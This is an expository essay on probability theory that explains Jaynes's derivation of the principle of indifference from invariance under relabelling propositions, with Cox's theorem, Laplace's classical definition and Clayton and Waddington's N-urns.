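# Jaynes's principle of indifference as invariance under renaming of propositions

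## Plausibility, propositions and equally possible cases

The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the available information does not distinguish. A gambler who knows only that a die has six faces gives each face a probability of one sixth, and gives each side of an unfamiliar coin a probability of one half. Jacob Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who founded much of probability theory, thought the rule too obvious to need a name. Nineteenth-century critics attacked it as the "principle of insufficient reason", and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921.

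The physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, justified the rule differently. If a reasoner's information does not distinguish between two propositions, swapping their labels leaves the reasoner's state of knowledge unchanged, so a consistent reasoner must find them equally plausible. Clayton and Waddington later formalized this as the requirement that a plausibility stay the same when the letters in a question, and in the information behind it, are replaced one for one by other letters. How much of the old rule this requirement can recover depends on what counts as a letter, what counts as information, and what a plausibility is.

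### The classical definition

Bernoulli defined probability by counting, and the definition held for some 150 years. Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of a work from 1814, makes it his first principle that the probability of an event is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases. For an even number on a die, that is three over six. Laplace requires that the cases be equally possible. If they are not, one must first find the possibility of each case, which he ranks among the most delicate tasks in the theory, and then add up the possibilities of the favourable ones.

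Laplace shows why with the example of throwing a symmetrical coin twice and finding the probability of at least one head. There are four equally possible cases (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), and three include a head, so the probability is 3/4. The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that a head on the first throw makes the second unnecessary, which leaves three cases (heads at once, tails then heads, tails twice). If these were equally possible, the probability would be 2/3. Laplace objects that heads at once has probability 1/2 and each of the others only 1/4, because heads at once combines two of the original four cases.

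The objection is surely right for an ordinary coin, but Laplace has used the probabilities of the cases to decide which cases are equally possible, when his definition was supposed to derive probabilities from equally possible cases. If "equally possible" just means "equally probable", the definition presupposes what it should define. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, grants that the proviso "arguably makes the definition circular", but then derives the ratio of cases as a theorem that needs no proviso.

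Laplace gives a partial answer elsewhere in *A Philosophical Essay*, where he describes equally possible cases as those we are "equally undecided about". Indecision depends on what a person knows and can be described without mentioning probability, so this reading avoids the circularity. But we still need a test for when information really does leave a person equally undecided, since d'Alembert could have claimed to be equally undecided about his three cases. We also need a reason why equal indecision should produce equal numbers.

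### Propositions and truth assignments

Filling either gap requires an exact account of what a person's information is, and elementary logic provides one. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. A propositional symbol is a letter that stands for a proposition that one does not break down further. One builds formulas from these symbols using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" in the sense of "at least one" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔).

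Van Horn's example is a die. Let s₁ stand for "1 comes up", s₂ for "2 comes up", and so on to s₆. Nothing in the letters themselves prevents s₂ and s₅ from both being true, or all six from being false. The knowledge that the die shows exactly one number must therefore enter as a formula of its own:

(s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ … ∨ s₆) ∧ ¬(s₁ ∧ s₂) ∧ ¬(s₁ ∧ s₃) ∧ … ∧ ¬(s₅ ∧ s₆)

with one "not both" clause for each of the fifteen pairs. Call this formula X.

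A truth assignment is a choice of true or false for every symbol in use, so six symbols allow 2⁶ = 64 of them. A truth assignment satisfies a formula if it makes the formula true. Only six of the 64 satisfy X, and each makes exactly one of the six symbols true. These six correspond one to one to the ways the die can land, so a list of possible cases can come from a formula. Extra information can shorten the list. For example, if we also know that the number is odd, s₁ ∨ s₃ ∨ s₅, only three truth assignments remain.

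A formula A is a logical consequence of X if every truth assignment that satisfies X also satisfies A. For instance, it follows from the die formula that 2 and 5 do not both come up. Two formulas are logically equivalent if exactly the same truth assignments satisfy them. Formulas that are not logically equivalent may still be equivalent assuming X, which means that they agree on every truth assignment that satisfies X. For example, when all six symbols are false, "the number is odd" is false and "the number is not even", ¬(s₂ ∨ s₄ ∨ s₆), is true. But X excludes that truth assignment, and the two formulas agree on the six it allows.

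Van Horn points out that even deductive logic partially ranks propositions by plausibility. Given X, every truth assignment that makes s₁ true also makes s₁ ∨ s₂ true, but the assignment in which only s₂ is true satisfies only s₁ ∨ s₂. "A 1 or a 2" is therefore strictly more plausible than "a 1". Logic does not rank s₁ against s₂, because neither follows from the other, and the principle of indifference is a proposal about such pairs.

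Some arguments about indifference use the internal structure of propositions, namely predicates and names of individuals. A predicate stands for a property or a relation and a name for an individual, so Red(a) means that the individual a is red. As long as there are finitely many individuals, propositional symbols can express the same statements. Two individuals a and b and the predicate "red" yield two basic sentences, Red(a) and Red(b), and hence four truth assignments; "everything is red" becomes Red(a) ∧ Red(b). The relation "x precedes y" among three individuals yields nine basic sentences, including "a precedes a". The premise must explicitly exclude that sentence if it is to be ruled out, just as it must state that a die shows only one number. The internal structure of these sentences makes no difference to deductive logic.

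### Jaynes's robot

Deduction settles a question only when the premises imply the answer, and outside mathematics they seldom do. In one of Jaynes's examples, the premise is that if it is going to rain by ten o'clock, the sky will cloud over before ten. Clouds at a quarter to ten don't prove that it will rain, but they make rain more plausible, and darker clouds make it more plausible still. Jaynes wanted rules for such inferences that would include ordinary logic as a special case. To keep human psychology out of the problem, he framed the task as designing the rules by which an imaginary robot should reason if we are to trust it with our own problems.

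The notation A | X, read "A given X", stands for the plausibility of A when X is all the reasoner knows. A is the query and X the premise. With X as the die formula, s₂ | X is the plausibility of rolling a 2, and

s₁ ∨ s₂ | (s₁ ∨ s₃ ∨ s₅) ∧ X

is the plausibility of a 1 or a 2 given that the number is odd. A plausibility is not yet a probability, a word that Jaynes holds back until he has shown which numbers deserve it.

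Jaynes calls his conditions on the robot desiderata because they state goals rather than assert that anything is true. Desideratum I is that real numbers represent degrees of plausibility, with larger numbers for more plausible propositions. Desideratum II is qualitative agreement with common sense. For example, if new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, then "not A" must become less plausible, and "A and B" must not become less plausible.

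Desideratum III is consistency, which Jaynes divides into three parts. IIIa requires all ways of reasoning out a conclusion to lead to the same result. IIIb requires the robot to take account of all the relevant evidence it has. IIIc requires it to assign equal plausibilities in equivalent states of knowledge, and Jaynes later derives the principle of indifference from this requirement. He regards I, II and IIIa as rules for the robot's inner workings, and IIIb and IIIc as rules for how its numbers relate to the outside world.

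### What Cox's theorem delivers

The inner rules alone yield a striking result. The physicist R. T. Cox published it in 1946, and Jaynes (1995), in the draft of *Probability Theory*, rebuilds the derivation step by step. Start with the plausibility that A and B are both true. A reasoner can first judge B and then judge A on the supposition that B holds, which suggests that two numbers are enough:

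A ∧ B | X = F(B | X, A | B ∧ X)

for some function F. The separate plausibilities A | X and B | X would not be enough. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that the same person has a brown right eye, but hardly plausible that both are true. Blue eyes and black hair, on the other hand, go together easily.

Now take three propositions. One can group them as (A ∧ B) ∧ C or as A ∧ (B ∧ C), and by IIIa the grouping must not affect the answer. Write x for C | X, y for B | C ∧ X and z for A | B ∧ C ∧ X. The condition becomes

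F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

If F is continuous and strictly increasing, every solution is multiplication in disguise: some continuous, increasing change of scale turns F(x, y) into an ordinary product. A second argument of the same type deals with negation. It assumes that the plausibility of ¬A depends only on the plausibility of A, and it shows that on a suitable scale the two add up to 1. On that scale, which is the scale of probabilities and which the letter P marks, the results are the product rule and the sum rule:

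P(A ∧ B | X) = P(A | B ∧ X) × P(B | X)

P(A | X) + P(¬A | X) = 1

The rest of finite probability theory follows from these two rules, and so does the inference about the weather. Since rain by ten guarantees clouds, the product rule makes the probability of rain given clouds equal to the probability of rain divided by the probability of clouds. If the probability of rain is 0.2 and that of clouds is 0.5, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.4. The increase would be larger if clouds were less probable.

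The theorem holds only up to a change of scale. A robot that stored the square of each probability would store 0.25 for heads and 0.25 for tails, where another stored 0.5 for each. Its numbers would break the sum rule, but their square roots would match the other robot's numbers in every case. Jaynes compares this choice of scale to that of a temperature scale. Physicists use the Kelvin scale because the laws of thermodynamics take their simplest form on it.

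Critics have disputed most of Cox's assumptions, beginning with the use of a single number for each plausibility. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, describes a plausibility function on a finite domain whose rules for "and" and "not" satisfy Cox's smoothness requirements, but which cannot be rescaled into a probability. Excluding this counterexample requires the further assumption that plausibilities lie densely along the whole scale. No finite domain can meet that condition, so it rules out even a coin toss, as *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) observes. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, replies that a logic should serve all problems and all states of information, and that it would be odd to forbid whole ranges of the scale across all of them. This is a good reply if one wants a universal logic, as Jaynes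 did, but it has less force if one only wants rules for a single small problem.

### What it leaves open

The sum and product rules do not determine which probabilities to start from. Suppose two reasoners know only that a coin will land heads or tails, but not both. One assigns 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, while the other assigns 0.999 to heads and 0.001 to tails. Both obey the sum rule, since each pair adds up to 1.

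Two throws do not reveal an error in the second reasoner's probabilities either. Suppose both reasoners assume that one throw carries no information about the other. By the product rule, the first gives 0.25 to each of Laplace's four cases. The second gives 0.998001 to two heads, 0.000999 to each of the mixed cases and 0.000001 to two tails, and these also add up to 1. Both calculate correctly, but the first gives at least one head in two throws a probability of 0.75, and the second gives it 0.999999.

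The die allows the same freedom, since any six non-negative numbers that sum to 1 satisfy Cox's requirements. Van Horn's proof that the requirements are compatible with one another relies on this freedom. To show that some system meets them all, he uses probability distributions, both uniform and non-uniform, as the states of information. Because so many distributions satisfy the requirements, they cannot single out one. In a footnote, Van Horn calls the assignment of prior probabilities, from which inference proceeds, "a separate issue".

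Jaynes agrees that the sum and product rules do not determine the numerical values of probabilities. He calls translating information into numbers an open-ended problem, because the information can be arbitrarily complicated. For the simplest case, in which the information favours none of the listed possibilities, he thinks the answer is already contained in desiderata IIIb and IIIc, which the derivation of the rules did not use.

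## Jaynes's argument from two relabelled problems

The derivation depends on desideratum IIIc, which Jaynes states as "The robot always represents equivalent states of knowledge by equivalent plausibility assignments." He adds that if the robot has the same knowledge in two problems, except perhaps for the labels of the propositions, it must assign the same plausibilities in both. Because the labels may differ, we can apply the rule to any single problem by listing its propositions in another order and comparing the resulting problem with the original.

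Jaynes expects most readers to guess the conclusion at once, but he asks them to suppress the guess because they can't tell from intuition alone when the conclusion holds. He thinks the theory made no progress for some 150 years because people argued about this point from conflicting intuitions.

### Probabilities that sum to one

The argument concerns a list of propositions A₁, …, Aₙ, exactly one of which is true. The sum and product rules already restrict the probabilities on such a list, because together they imply a rule for "or":

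P(A₁ ∨ A₂ | B) = P(A₁ | B) + P(A₂ | B) − P(A₁ ∧ A₂ | B)

The subtraction corrects for counting twice the cases in which both propositions hold. With three propositions, applying the rule twice produces seven terms: the three single probabilities, minus those of the three pairs, plus that of all three together. If B implies that no two of the propositions are true together, the last four terms are zero and only the single probabilities remain. The same holds for any number of mutually exclusive propositions. If B also implies that at least one of them is true, the list is exhaustive, and

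P(A₁ | B) + … + P(Aₙ | B) = 1.

Most textbooks take the addition rule for mutually exclusive propositions as an axiom, whereas Jaynes derives it from consistency. But the condition that n probabilities sum to 1 is only one equation, so it cannot determine their individual values.

### Swapping two labels

Suppose that a cheque is in one of three sealed envelopes, coloured blue, green and grey. Let A₁ be the proposition that it is in the blue envelope, A₂ that it is in the green one, and A₃ that it is in the grey one. B states that exactly one of these is true and contains nothing else. Problem I is to find the probabilities of A₁, A₂ and A₃ given B. Problem II has the same propositions and the same information, but the first two labels have changed places:

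A′₁ = A₂

A′₂ = A₁

A′₃ = A₃

A′₁ is now the proposition that the cheque is in the green envelope. In a longer list, the propositions from the third onwards keep their labels. P denotes the probabilities the robot assigns in Problem I, and Q denotes those it assigns in Problem II.

Jaynes first compares the same proposition across the two problems. A₁ and A′₂ both place the cheque in the blue envelope, and the robot knows the same about that envelope each time. So

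P(A₁ | B) = Q(A′₂ | B)

P(A₂ | B) = Q(A′₁ | B)

He calls these the transformation equations, and they hold whatever B contains. If B included a witness's testimony that the cheque went into the blue envelope, the robot might give A₁ a probability of 0.9. It would then have to give A′₂ a probability of 0.9 as well.

Next he compares the same label across the two problems. This step requires B to be indifferent between A₁ and A₂, which means that whatever B contains about one of them, it also contains about the other. In that case the robot approaches Problem II in exactly the state of knowledge in which it approached Problem I, labels included. Both times it knows that exactly one of a first, a second and a third proposition is true, and no more. Desideratum IIIc then requires

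P(A₁ | B) = Q(A′₁ | B)

P(A₂ | B) = Q(A′₂ | B)

These are the symmetry equations. They would not hold if we had the witness's testimony, because it would favour the first proposition on the list in Problem I and the second in Problem II.

The conclusion takes one more line. P(A₁ | B) equals Q(A′₁ | B) by symmetry, and Q(A′₁ | B) equals P(A₂ | B) by transformation, so

P(A₁ | B) = P(A₂ | B).

### Which premise does the work

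Two badly designed robots show what each pair of equations excludes. Suppose one robot gives 0.5 to the first proposition on its list, 0.3 to the second and 0.2 to the third. Its numbers depend only on position, so it satisfies the symmetry equations. But it violates the transformation equations, because it gives the blue envelope 0.5 in Problem I and 0.3 in Problem II. A second robot gives blue 0.5, green 0.3 and grey 0.2, whatever their order on the list. It satisfies the transformation equations but violates the symmetry equations, because it gives the first proposition 0.5 in Problem I and 0.3 in Problem II, although it has the same information about the first proposition in both problems.

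Hardly anyone would defend the robot that goes by position, since reshuffling the list would change the probabilities it assigns. The robot that favours blue is easier to defend, because one could argue that A₁ and A₂ differ in meaning as well as in label, and that a reasoner may respond to that difference.

The reply must come from desideratum IIIb, which Jaynes invokes at the start of the discussion but does not mention again in the derivation. IIIb requires the robot to use all its relevant evidence, so B must contain that evidence. If the robot knows something about blue envelopes that makes them more likely to hold cheques, this belongs in B, and B is no longer indifferent. If it knows no such thing, its preference for blue has no basis in its information, and IIIc forbids that preference. The argument therefore rests on the symmetry equations, which depend on B being both complete and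 indifferent. They also depend on accepting that a preference without evidence is a fault, which some schools of probability deny.

Van Horn (2004), in *Unofficial Errata and Commentary for E. T. Jaynes's Probability Theory*, notes that Jaynes does not list all his precise assumptions in one place. Van Horn is writing about Cox's theorem, but the complaint also applies to the relabelling argument, whose key word, "indifferent", Jaynes explains only in ordinary language. Nobody will dispute whether B is indifferent when there are three envelopes and a one-line premise, but people do dispute it when the information is richer. Clayton and Waddington's formal renaming requirement replaces the word with a test on formulas.

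### From two propositions to n

One can reach the grey envelope by a second swap, of A₂ and A₃. Jaynes instead treats all n propositions together. Let A″₁, …, A″ₙ be the original propositions in any new order, and let R stand for the probabilities in this Problem III. If A″ₖ is the same proposition as Aᵢ, the transformation equation is P(Aᵢ | B) = R(A″ₖ | B). If B is indifferent among all n propositions, the symmetry equation is P(Aₖ | B) = R(A″ₖ | B). Together they give

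P(Aᵢ | B) = P(Aₖ | B).

There are n! possible orders, and every one of them produces equations of this kind, so all n probabilities must be equal. In fact one well-chosen order is enough. Move every proposition up one place and put the first one last, so that with three propositions A″₁ = A₂, A″₂ = A₃ and A″₃ = A₁. The equations then link A₂ to A₁, A₃ to A₂, and A₁ to A₃, which leaves nothing out. Since n equal numbers that sum to 1 must each be 1/n,

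P(Aᵢ | B) = 1/n for every i.

Jaynes calls this result the principle of indifference. If a robot assigned any other probabilities, permuting the labels would produce a second problem in which its state of knowledge was the same but its answers were different.

### A loaded die

Let A₁ to A₆ be the six faces of a die, and let B state that exactly one face comes up and that the die is loaded in favour of six. If the labels of A₁ and A₆ are swapped, the transformation equations still hold, since "six comes up" has the same probability under either label. But in Problem I the robot knows that the loading favours the last proposition on its list, and in Problem II it knows that the loading favours the first. Because these are different states of knowledge, IIIc does not apply and no symmetry equation follows.

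The argument does apply to the other five faces, provided that B contains no other information. Swapping any two of them leaves the information unchanged, so the five share equally the probability not assigned to six. The argument does not determine the probability of six, but if that probability is 1/4, each of the others has probability 0.15.

People who know that a die is loaded to favour six usually also know how its faces are arranged. On an ordinary die 1 lies opposite 6, 2 opposite 5 and 3 opposite 4. A weight that favours six sits near the face marked 1 and makes 1 less likely than the four side faces. A robot that knows this can no longer treat 1 like 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nor can it exchange 2 and 3 alone, because that would put 3 opposite 5. But a quarter turn about the axis through 1 and 6 takes 2 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 2, and it keeps opposite faces opposite. The turn leaves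 the robot's information unchanged, so the four side faces are equally probable. The argument works here with a cyclic reordering but not with a swap of 2 and 3, which is a good reason to state it for permutations in general.

### Ten balls in an urn

Jaynes next recovers the classical definition of probability. An urn contains ten balls of identical size and weight, numbered 1 to 10. Balls 4, 6 and 7 are red and the other seven are white (his own three special balls are black). Someone shakes the urn and, blindfolded, draws one ball. Let Aᵢ be the proposition that this is ball i. He judges the information indifferent among the ten propositions, so each has probability 1/10. Drawing a red ball means drawing 4, 6 or 7, and since these exclude one another their probabilities add:

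P(red | B) = P(A₄ | B) + P(A₆ | B) + P(A₇ | B) = 3/10.

If M of the N balls are red, the probability of drawing a red ball is M/N. This is the classical ratio of cases, except that Jaynes replaces the requirement that the cases be equally possible with a condition on the information, which one can check without knowing any probabilities.

The same condition rules out treating d'Alembert's three cases for two throws of a coin as equally likely. Suppose B states only that each throw lands heads or tails. Exchanging heads and tails on either throw leaves B unchanged, and such exchanges can turn any of Laplace's four cases into any other, so each has probability 1/4. No such exchange turns "heads at once" into "tails, then heads", because the first concerns a single throw and the second concerns two.

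The urn itself needs more care than Jaynes gives it. His B includes the statement of which balls have the special colour, and that statement is not symmetric. If we swap the labels of balls 4 and 5, B makes 5, 6 and 7 the red ones. Strictly, then, B is indifferent among the three red balls and among the seven white ones, but not between a red ball and a white one. If each red ball has probability r and each white ball w, the argument yields only

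3r + 7w = 1.

A robot with r = 0.2 and w = 2/35 satisfies this equation and gives red a probability of 0.6.

There are two ways to repair the step. The first is to leave colour out of B, on the grounds that it cannot influence a blindfolded draw from balls of the same size and weight. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgment about which facts are relevant, which swapping labels does not provide. The second is to assign 1/10 to each ball from the numbers alone, and then introduce "red" as an abbreviation for "4, 6 or 7". The abbreviation adds no information about any ball, and the probability of red is 3/10 by addition. This repair is cleaner, though it assumes that introducing an abbreviation never changes the probabilities already assigned.

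### The scale of plausibility

Cox's theorem leaves the scale open, which raises the question of whether each scale gives a different system of reasoning. Jaynes thinks that the value 1/n also answers this question.

The symmetry argument works on any scale, so it cannot determine which one to use. It shows only that the six faces of a die get the same number, which is 1/36 for a robot that stores squared probabilities. By the sum rule, the six equal probabilities must add up to 1, so each is 1/6 whatever the robot stores. The information therefore determines the probability, but the stored number also depends on how the engineers built the robot's memory.

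Jaynes had introduced p as an arbitrary increasing function of plausibility, but he therefore now calls plausibility an arbitrary increasing function of p, and he has no further use for plausibility. He calls p a probability only at this point, because he has now shown that the data of a problem can determine the value of p.

Urns can then provide a scale for plausibility. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.3 regards it as exactly as plausible as drawing a red ball from an urn in which three of the ten balls are red. Urns with more balls make the scale as fine as one likes.

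Jaynes then says, without restriction, that p is "rigidly fixed by the data". His derivation establishes this only for information that treats every proposition on a finite list alike, and for the probabilities that follow from those values by the sum and product rules. It doesn't cover the loaded die, because B left the probability of six open. Jaynes expects later principles to cover more cases, so his general claim is better read as a research programme than as a result.

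### Two problems and two people

Before the book, Jaynes stated this requirement in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). Two problems with the same prior information should get the same prior probabilities, which are those a reasoner assigns before taking new data into account. He remarks that it seems psychologically impossible to quarrel with this, and that it may look too trivial to have any content. It gains content when someone finds two problems that look different but involve the same information. The book uses two listings of the same propositions, while the paper mainly uses two descriptions of a continuous quantity, related by a group of transformations. In the book, Jaynes calls his derivation a "baby" version of the paper's method.

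The only difference in wording is that the 1968 statement does not mention labels, so it leaves open whether two problems that differ only in their labels count as having the same information. The book's parenthesis about labelling settles this, and the relabelling argument depends on it.

The paper also applies the requirement to people, arguing that two people with the same relevant prior information should assign the same prior probability. Jaynes is opposing the "personalistic" school of the statistician Leonard Savage, which allows them to differ without either being unreasonable. He thinks personalistic probability belongs to psychology and has no place in applied statistics. He agrees that a prior probability is subjective in that it describes a state of knowledge, but he wants it to be objective in that it does not depend on the personality of whoever has the knowledge. For instance,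 an engineer's opinion about a machine's reliability deserves respect when calculations of stress and wear support it, and the analysis should then use those calculations rather than the opinion.

The derivation in the book needs less than the demand that people with equal information agree, because it only compares one robot's answers to two problems. When the information is indifferent among n propositions, every robot that obeys IIIc assigns each a probability of 1/n, so any two such robots agree without a further rule. But with the loaded die, one robot may give six a probability of 1/4 and another 1/2, and each may keep its probability for the favoured face however one relabels the list. The demand for agreement would rule this out, but would not determine which robot has to change.

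Jaynes gives the example of someone who learns that a certain quantity has at least a 90 per cent probability of exceeding 10. They can reject any probability assignment that conflicts with this statement, but Jaynes concedes that it is less clear how the statement could lead to a unique assignment.

### Knowledge or ignorance

The old name "insufficient reason" suggests that the principle draws its conclusions from ignorance. Jaynes addresses this charge under the heading "Is indifference based on knowledge or ignorance?", in a chapter that distinguishes the value of a probability from its stability under new evidence. A person might assign a probability of 1/2 both to heads on a penny they have examined and found to be honest and to the proposition that there was once life on Mars. A short run of tails would hardly change the first probability, but a single new fact about Mars could change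 the second completely. Jaynes represents this difference with a second probability distribution over the possible values of the first probability, which is narrow for the penny and wide for Mars.

Suppose one robot knows that its die is fair, meaning that each throw gives every face a probability of 1/6 whatever the earlier throws were. Another knows that its die is loaded, so that one face has probability 1/2 and each of the others has probability 1/10, but it has no information about which face is the likelier one. Relabelling the faces leaves each robot's information unchanged, so both give six a probability of 1/6 on the first throw.

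Now let a six come up on both dice. The robot with the fair die still expects a six with probability 1/6. The other robot had given the hypothesis "six is the favoured face" a probability of 1/6, and by the product rule the throw raises this to 1/2. Its probability for another six becomes

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.3.

The equal probabilities on the first throw came from knowledge of the mechanism in one case and from ignorance of the direction of a known bias in the other. The relabelling argument covers both cases because it depends only on whether the information is symmetric between the propositions. It does not require the die to be physically symmetric or imply that the faces will come up equally often.

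The argument also never starts from complete ignorance. Even for the three envelopes, B has to include which propositions are on the list and that exactly one of them is true. Without this information, the symmetry equations could still make the probabilities equal, but the probabilities would not have to sum to 1.

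## Invariance under one-to-one renaming

Jaynes's argument depends on whether the background information is indifferent between two propositions, and he left that to the reader's judgment. Clayton and Waddington (2017), in *Bridging the Intuition Gap in Cox's Theorem*, replaced the judgment with a condition on formulas. They wanted to prove Cox's theorem from more intuitive assumptions, of which Van Horn counts eleven. Assumption 2.3, which they call translation invariance, expresses Jaynes's idea. In Van Horn's account, it makes two plausibilities equal whenever a consistent one-to-one renaming of all the propositional symbols turns the query and premise of the first into those of the second.

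### How a renaming works

A renaming gives each symbol in use a replacement, and never gives two symbols the same one. One then makes all the replacements at once, in the query and the premise alike. If π is the map and π(A) is the formula A after the replacements, the requirement reads

A | X = π(A) | π(X).

For example, sending a to c and b to d gives

a | a ∨ b = c | c ∨ d.

If all you know is that at least one of two statements is true, the plausibility of the first does not depend on which letters you use for them. The replacements may also be the old letters in a new order. Sending a to b and b to a gives

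a | a → b = b | b → a.

The equation assigns the same plausibility to the "if" part of each conditional, given that conditional. The two premises are not equivalent, since a → b excludes only the case where a is true and b is false, and b → a excludes only the reverse. So the equation does not make a and b equally plausible given a single premise. Given a → b, b is more plausible than a, since b is true whenever a is and in one further case.

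We have to make the replacements simultaneously. If we first changed a to b throughout a → b, we would get b → b, and changing b to a would then give a → a. That formula is true under every truth assignment, so the premise would lose its content.

The map must be one-to-one for a similar reason. Given a ∨ b, a is uncertain, because b alone might be true. If a map sends both a and b to c, the query becomes c and the premise becomes c ∨ c, which is equivalent to c, so the query is now certain. If the invariance requirement allowed such maps, a would have to be certain given only a ∨ b. Worse, the premise "exactly one of a and b is true" would become a contradiction. The same problems arise if we rename a to b and leave b unchanged, so a replacement must be either a new letter or one that is also being renamed.

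Deductive validity is also invariant under one-to-one renaming. Replacing letters with letters never makes a valid inference invalid, but it can make an invalid inference valid if two different letters are replaced by the same one. For example, a does not follow from a ∨ b, but c follows from c ∨ c. A one-to-one renaming cannot have this effect, because reversing it would then make a valid inference invalid. The invariance requirement extends this property from certainty to intermediate plausibilities.

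### Symmetric premises

Suppose that swapping s and t turns a premise X into a formula X′ that is logically equivalent to X. Then

s | X = t | X′ = t | X.

The first equality is renaming invariance. The second relies on a separate assumption, which Clayton and Waddington also make, that replacing a premise with an equivalent one does not change any plausibility.

A symmetric premise need not look the same after the swap. Van Horn's example is (s ∨ t) ∧ ¬(s ∧ t), which becomes (t ∨ s) ∧ ¬(t ∧ s). The two are different strings of symbols, but the same truth assignments satisfy both. A premise is symmetric exactly when exchanging the values of s and t in every truth assignment that satisfies it gives the same set of assignments.

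This gives "indifferent" an exact test, which it lacked before. The first equality above replaces Jaynes's transformation equations, which compared the same proposition under two labels. His symmetry equations required a judgment that the robot's state of knowledge was the same in both problems, and a truth table now replaces that judgment.

Exactly one proposition in Jaynes's list had to be true, but the result also holds without that condition. Let s be "the kitchen smoke alarm works" and t "the hall smoke alarm works", and let the premise state only that at least one of them works. Both may work, so s and t are not mutually exclusive, but they are equally plausible because swapping them gives an equivalent premise. Or let s be "the first candidate is appointed" and t "the second candidate is appointed", for a post that may stay vacant, with the premise ¬(s ∧ t). These propositions are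 exclusive but not exhaustive, and the same symmetry makes them equally plausible. The symmetry does not determine how plausible they are in either case.

Sometimes other letters have to move too. Suppose each of two lamps has its own switch. Let s and t state that the first and second switches are on, and u and v that the first and second lamps are lit. The premise is

(s ↔ u) ∧ (t ↔ v).

Swapping s and t alone gives (t ↔ u) ∧ (s ↔ v), which describes crossed wiring. If we also swap u and v, we get back the original premise. So s and t are equally plausible, and so are u and v. In general, two symbols are equally plausible if some one-to-one renaming takes one to the other and leaves the premise equivalent to itself. The quarter turn of the loaded die, which moved four faces at once, was a renaming of this kind.

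### N-urns

Clayton and Waddington call a premise an "N-urn" if it states that exactly one of N symbols is true. The die formula is a 6-urn, and Jaynes's ten numbered balls form a 10-urn if we ignore their colours. Any permutation of the N symbols turns an N-urn into an equivalent premise.

It follows that all N symbols are equally plausible. Some permutation also sends any m symbols to any other m, so s₁ ∨ … ∨ sₘ is exactly as plausible as any other "or" of m symbols from the urn. Its plausibility therefore depends only on m and N, and we know this before choosing a numerical scale. The sum rule then gives m/N, as it did for Jaynes's urn. Clayton and Waddington thus obtain the classical ratio of cases as a theorem for N-urns.

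Only the premise has to be symmetric. The query "ball 4, 6 or 7" singles out three balls, but nothing in the premise about the 10-urn distinguishes one ball from another, so the answer is 3/10. The coloured balls were a problem because the premise stated which ball had which colour.

Extra information reduces the symmetry but does not always destroy it. If we learn that a die has landed on an odd number, permuting 1, 3 and 5 still leaves the premise equivalent to itself, so each has probability 1/3. "A 1 or a 2" also has probability 1/3, since the premise rules out the 2.

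N-urns also repair a weak point in Cox's theorem. Halpern's finite counterexample showed that Cox's derivation needs plausibilities that lie densely along the scale. In Van Horn's version, this condition concerns triples: the plausibility of A₁, that of A₂ given A₁, and that of A₃ given both. Every triple of values must have actual triples arbitrarily close to it, and urns provide them. On the finished probability scale, for example, if A₁ is "one of the first 50" in a 100-urn, A₂ is "one of the first 15" and A₃ is "one of the first 3", the triple is 50/100, 15/50 and 3/15, or 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Larger urns can come arbitrarily close to any other triple.

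Van Horn credits Clayton and Waddington with proving the density condition instead of assuming it. They also prove that Cox's function F for "and" is strictly increasing, without having to solve the equations that take up most of Cox's proof. Their approach works because one plausibility function covers urns of every size. A single finite problem would not contain enough urns.

### What renaming leaves open

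Most premises are not N-urns. Take a ∨ b again, and let x be the probability that both are true. Three truth assignments satisfy the premise: both true, a alone, and b alone. Swapping the letters exchanges the last two, so each has probability (1 − x)/2, and

P(a) = P(b) = x + (1 − x)/2 = (1 + x)/2.

Renaming a and b does not determine x, the probability that both are true. If x is 0.2, a has probability 0.6, and if x is 0.8, a has probability 0.9. Counting the three assignments equally would make x equal to 1/3 and P(a) equal to 2/3, but renaming does not justify this. A permutation of letters never changes how many are true, so it cannot turn "both" into "a alone".

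Invariance under renaming even allows x = 0, which would treat as impossible a case that the premise allows. A separate requirement has to exclude this value. In the comments on his forum post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn defends that requirement against a reader who finds it strong. He asks what basis one could have for giving probability 0 to a possible world that one's information does not rule out. That is a good reason to make x positive, but it does not determine how large x should be.

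The example generalizes. If a renaming turns a premise into an equivalent one, it permutes the truth assignments that satisfy the premise. Two of these assignments are in the same class if such a renaming carries one to the other. Assignments in the same class must have equal probabilities, but the symmetries do not constrain the total probability of each class.

An N-urn has a single class, so the symmetries determine all the probabilities. The premise a ∨ b has two classes. "At least one of a, b and c" has seven satisfying assignments in three classes: three assignments with one true letter, three with two, and one with all three. Swapping the letters does not preserve the premise a → b, so each of its three satisfying assignments forms its own class.

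Even comparisons between different premises cannot determine x, because many complete systems of probabilities satisfy renaming invariance. For any number p between 0 and 1, one such system makes each symbol true with probability p, independently of the others, and conditions on the premise. It treats all symbols alike, so it satisfies the invariance for every query and premise, and it obeys the sum and product rules.

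If p = 0.2, a and b are both true with probability 0.04, and each is true alone with probability 0.16. Given a ∨ b, the probability x that both are true is 0.04/0.36 = 1/9, and P(a) is 5/9. If p = 0.8, x is 2/3 and P(a) is 5/6. The two systems give the same probabilities for a 6-urn, however. Each of its six satisfying assignments has one true letter and five false ones, so each starts with probability p(1 − p)⁵ and ends up with 1/6.

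This freedom remains even when the premise is s ∨ ¬s, which conveys no information. Invariance under renaming makes s exactly as plausible as any other symbol would be in its place, but it does not give s a probability of 1/2, because a renaming replaces letters only with letters and so can never turn s into ¬s. The system above gives s probability p.

We get a probability of 1/2 for heads by using one letter for heads, another for tails, and the premise that exactly one of them is true (a 2-urn). If we instead use a single letter h and write tails as ¬h, there is no second letter to swap it with, so the argument doesn't apply.

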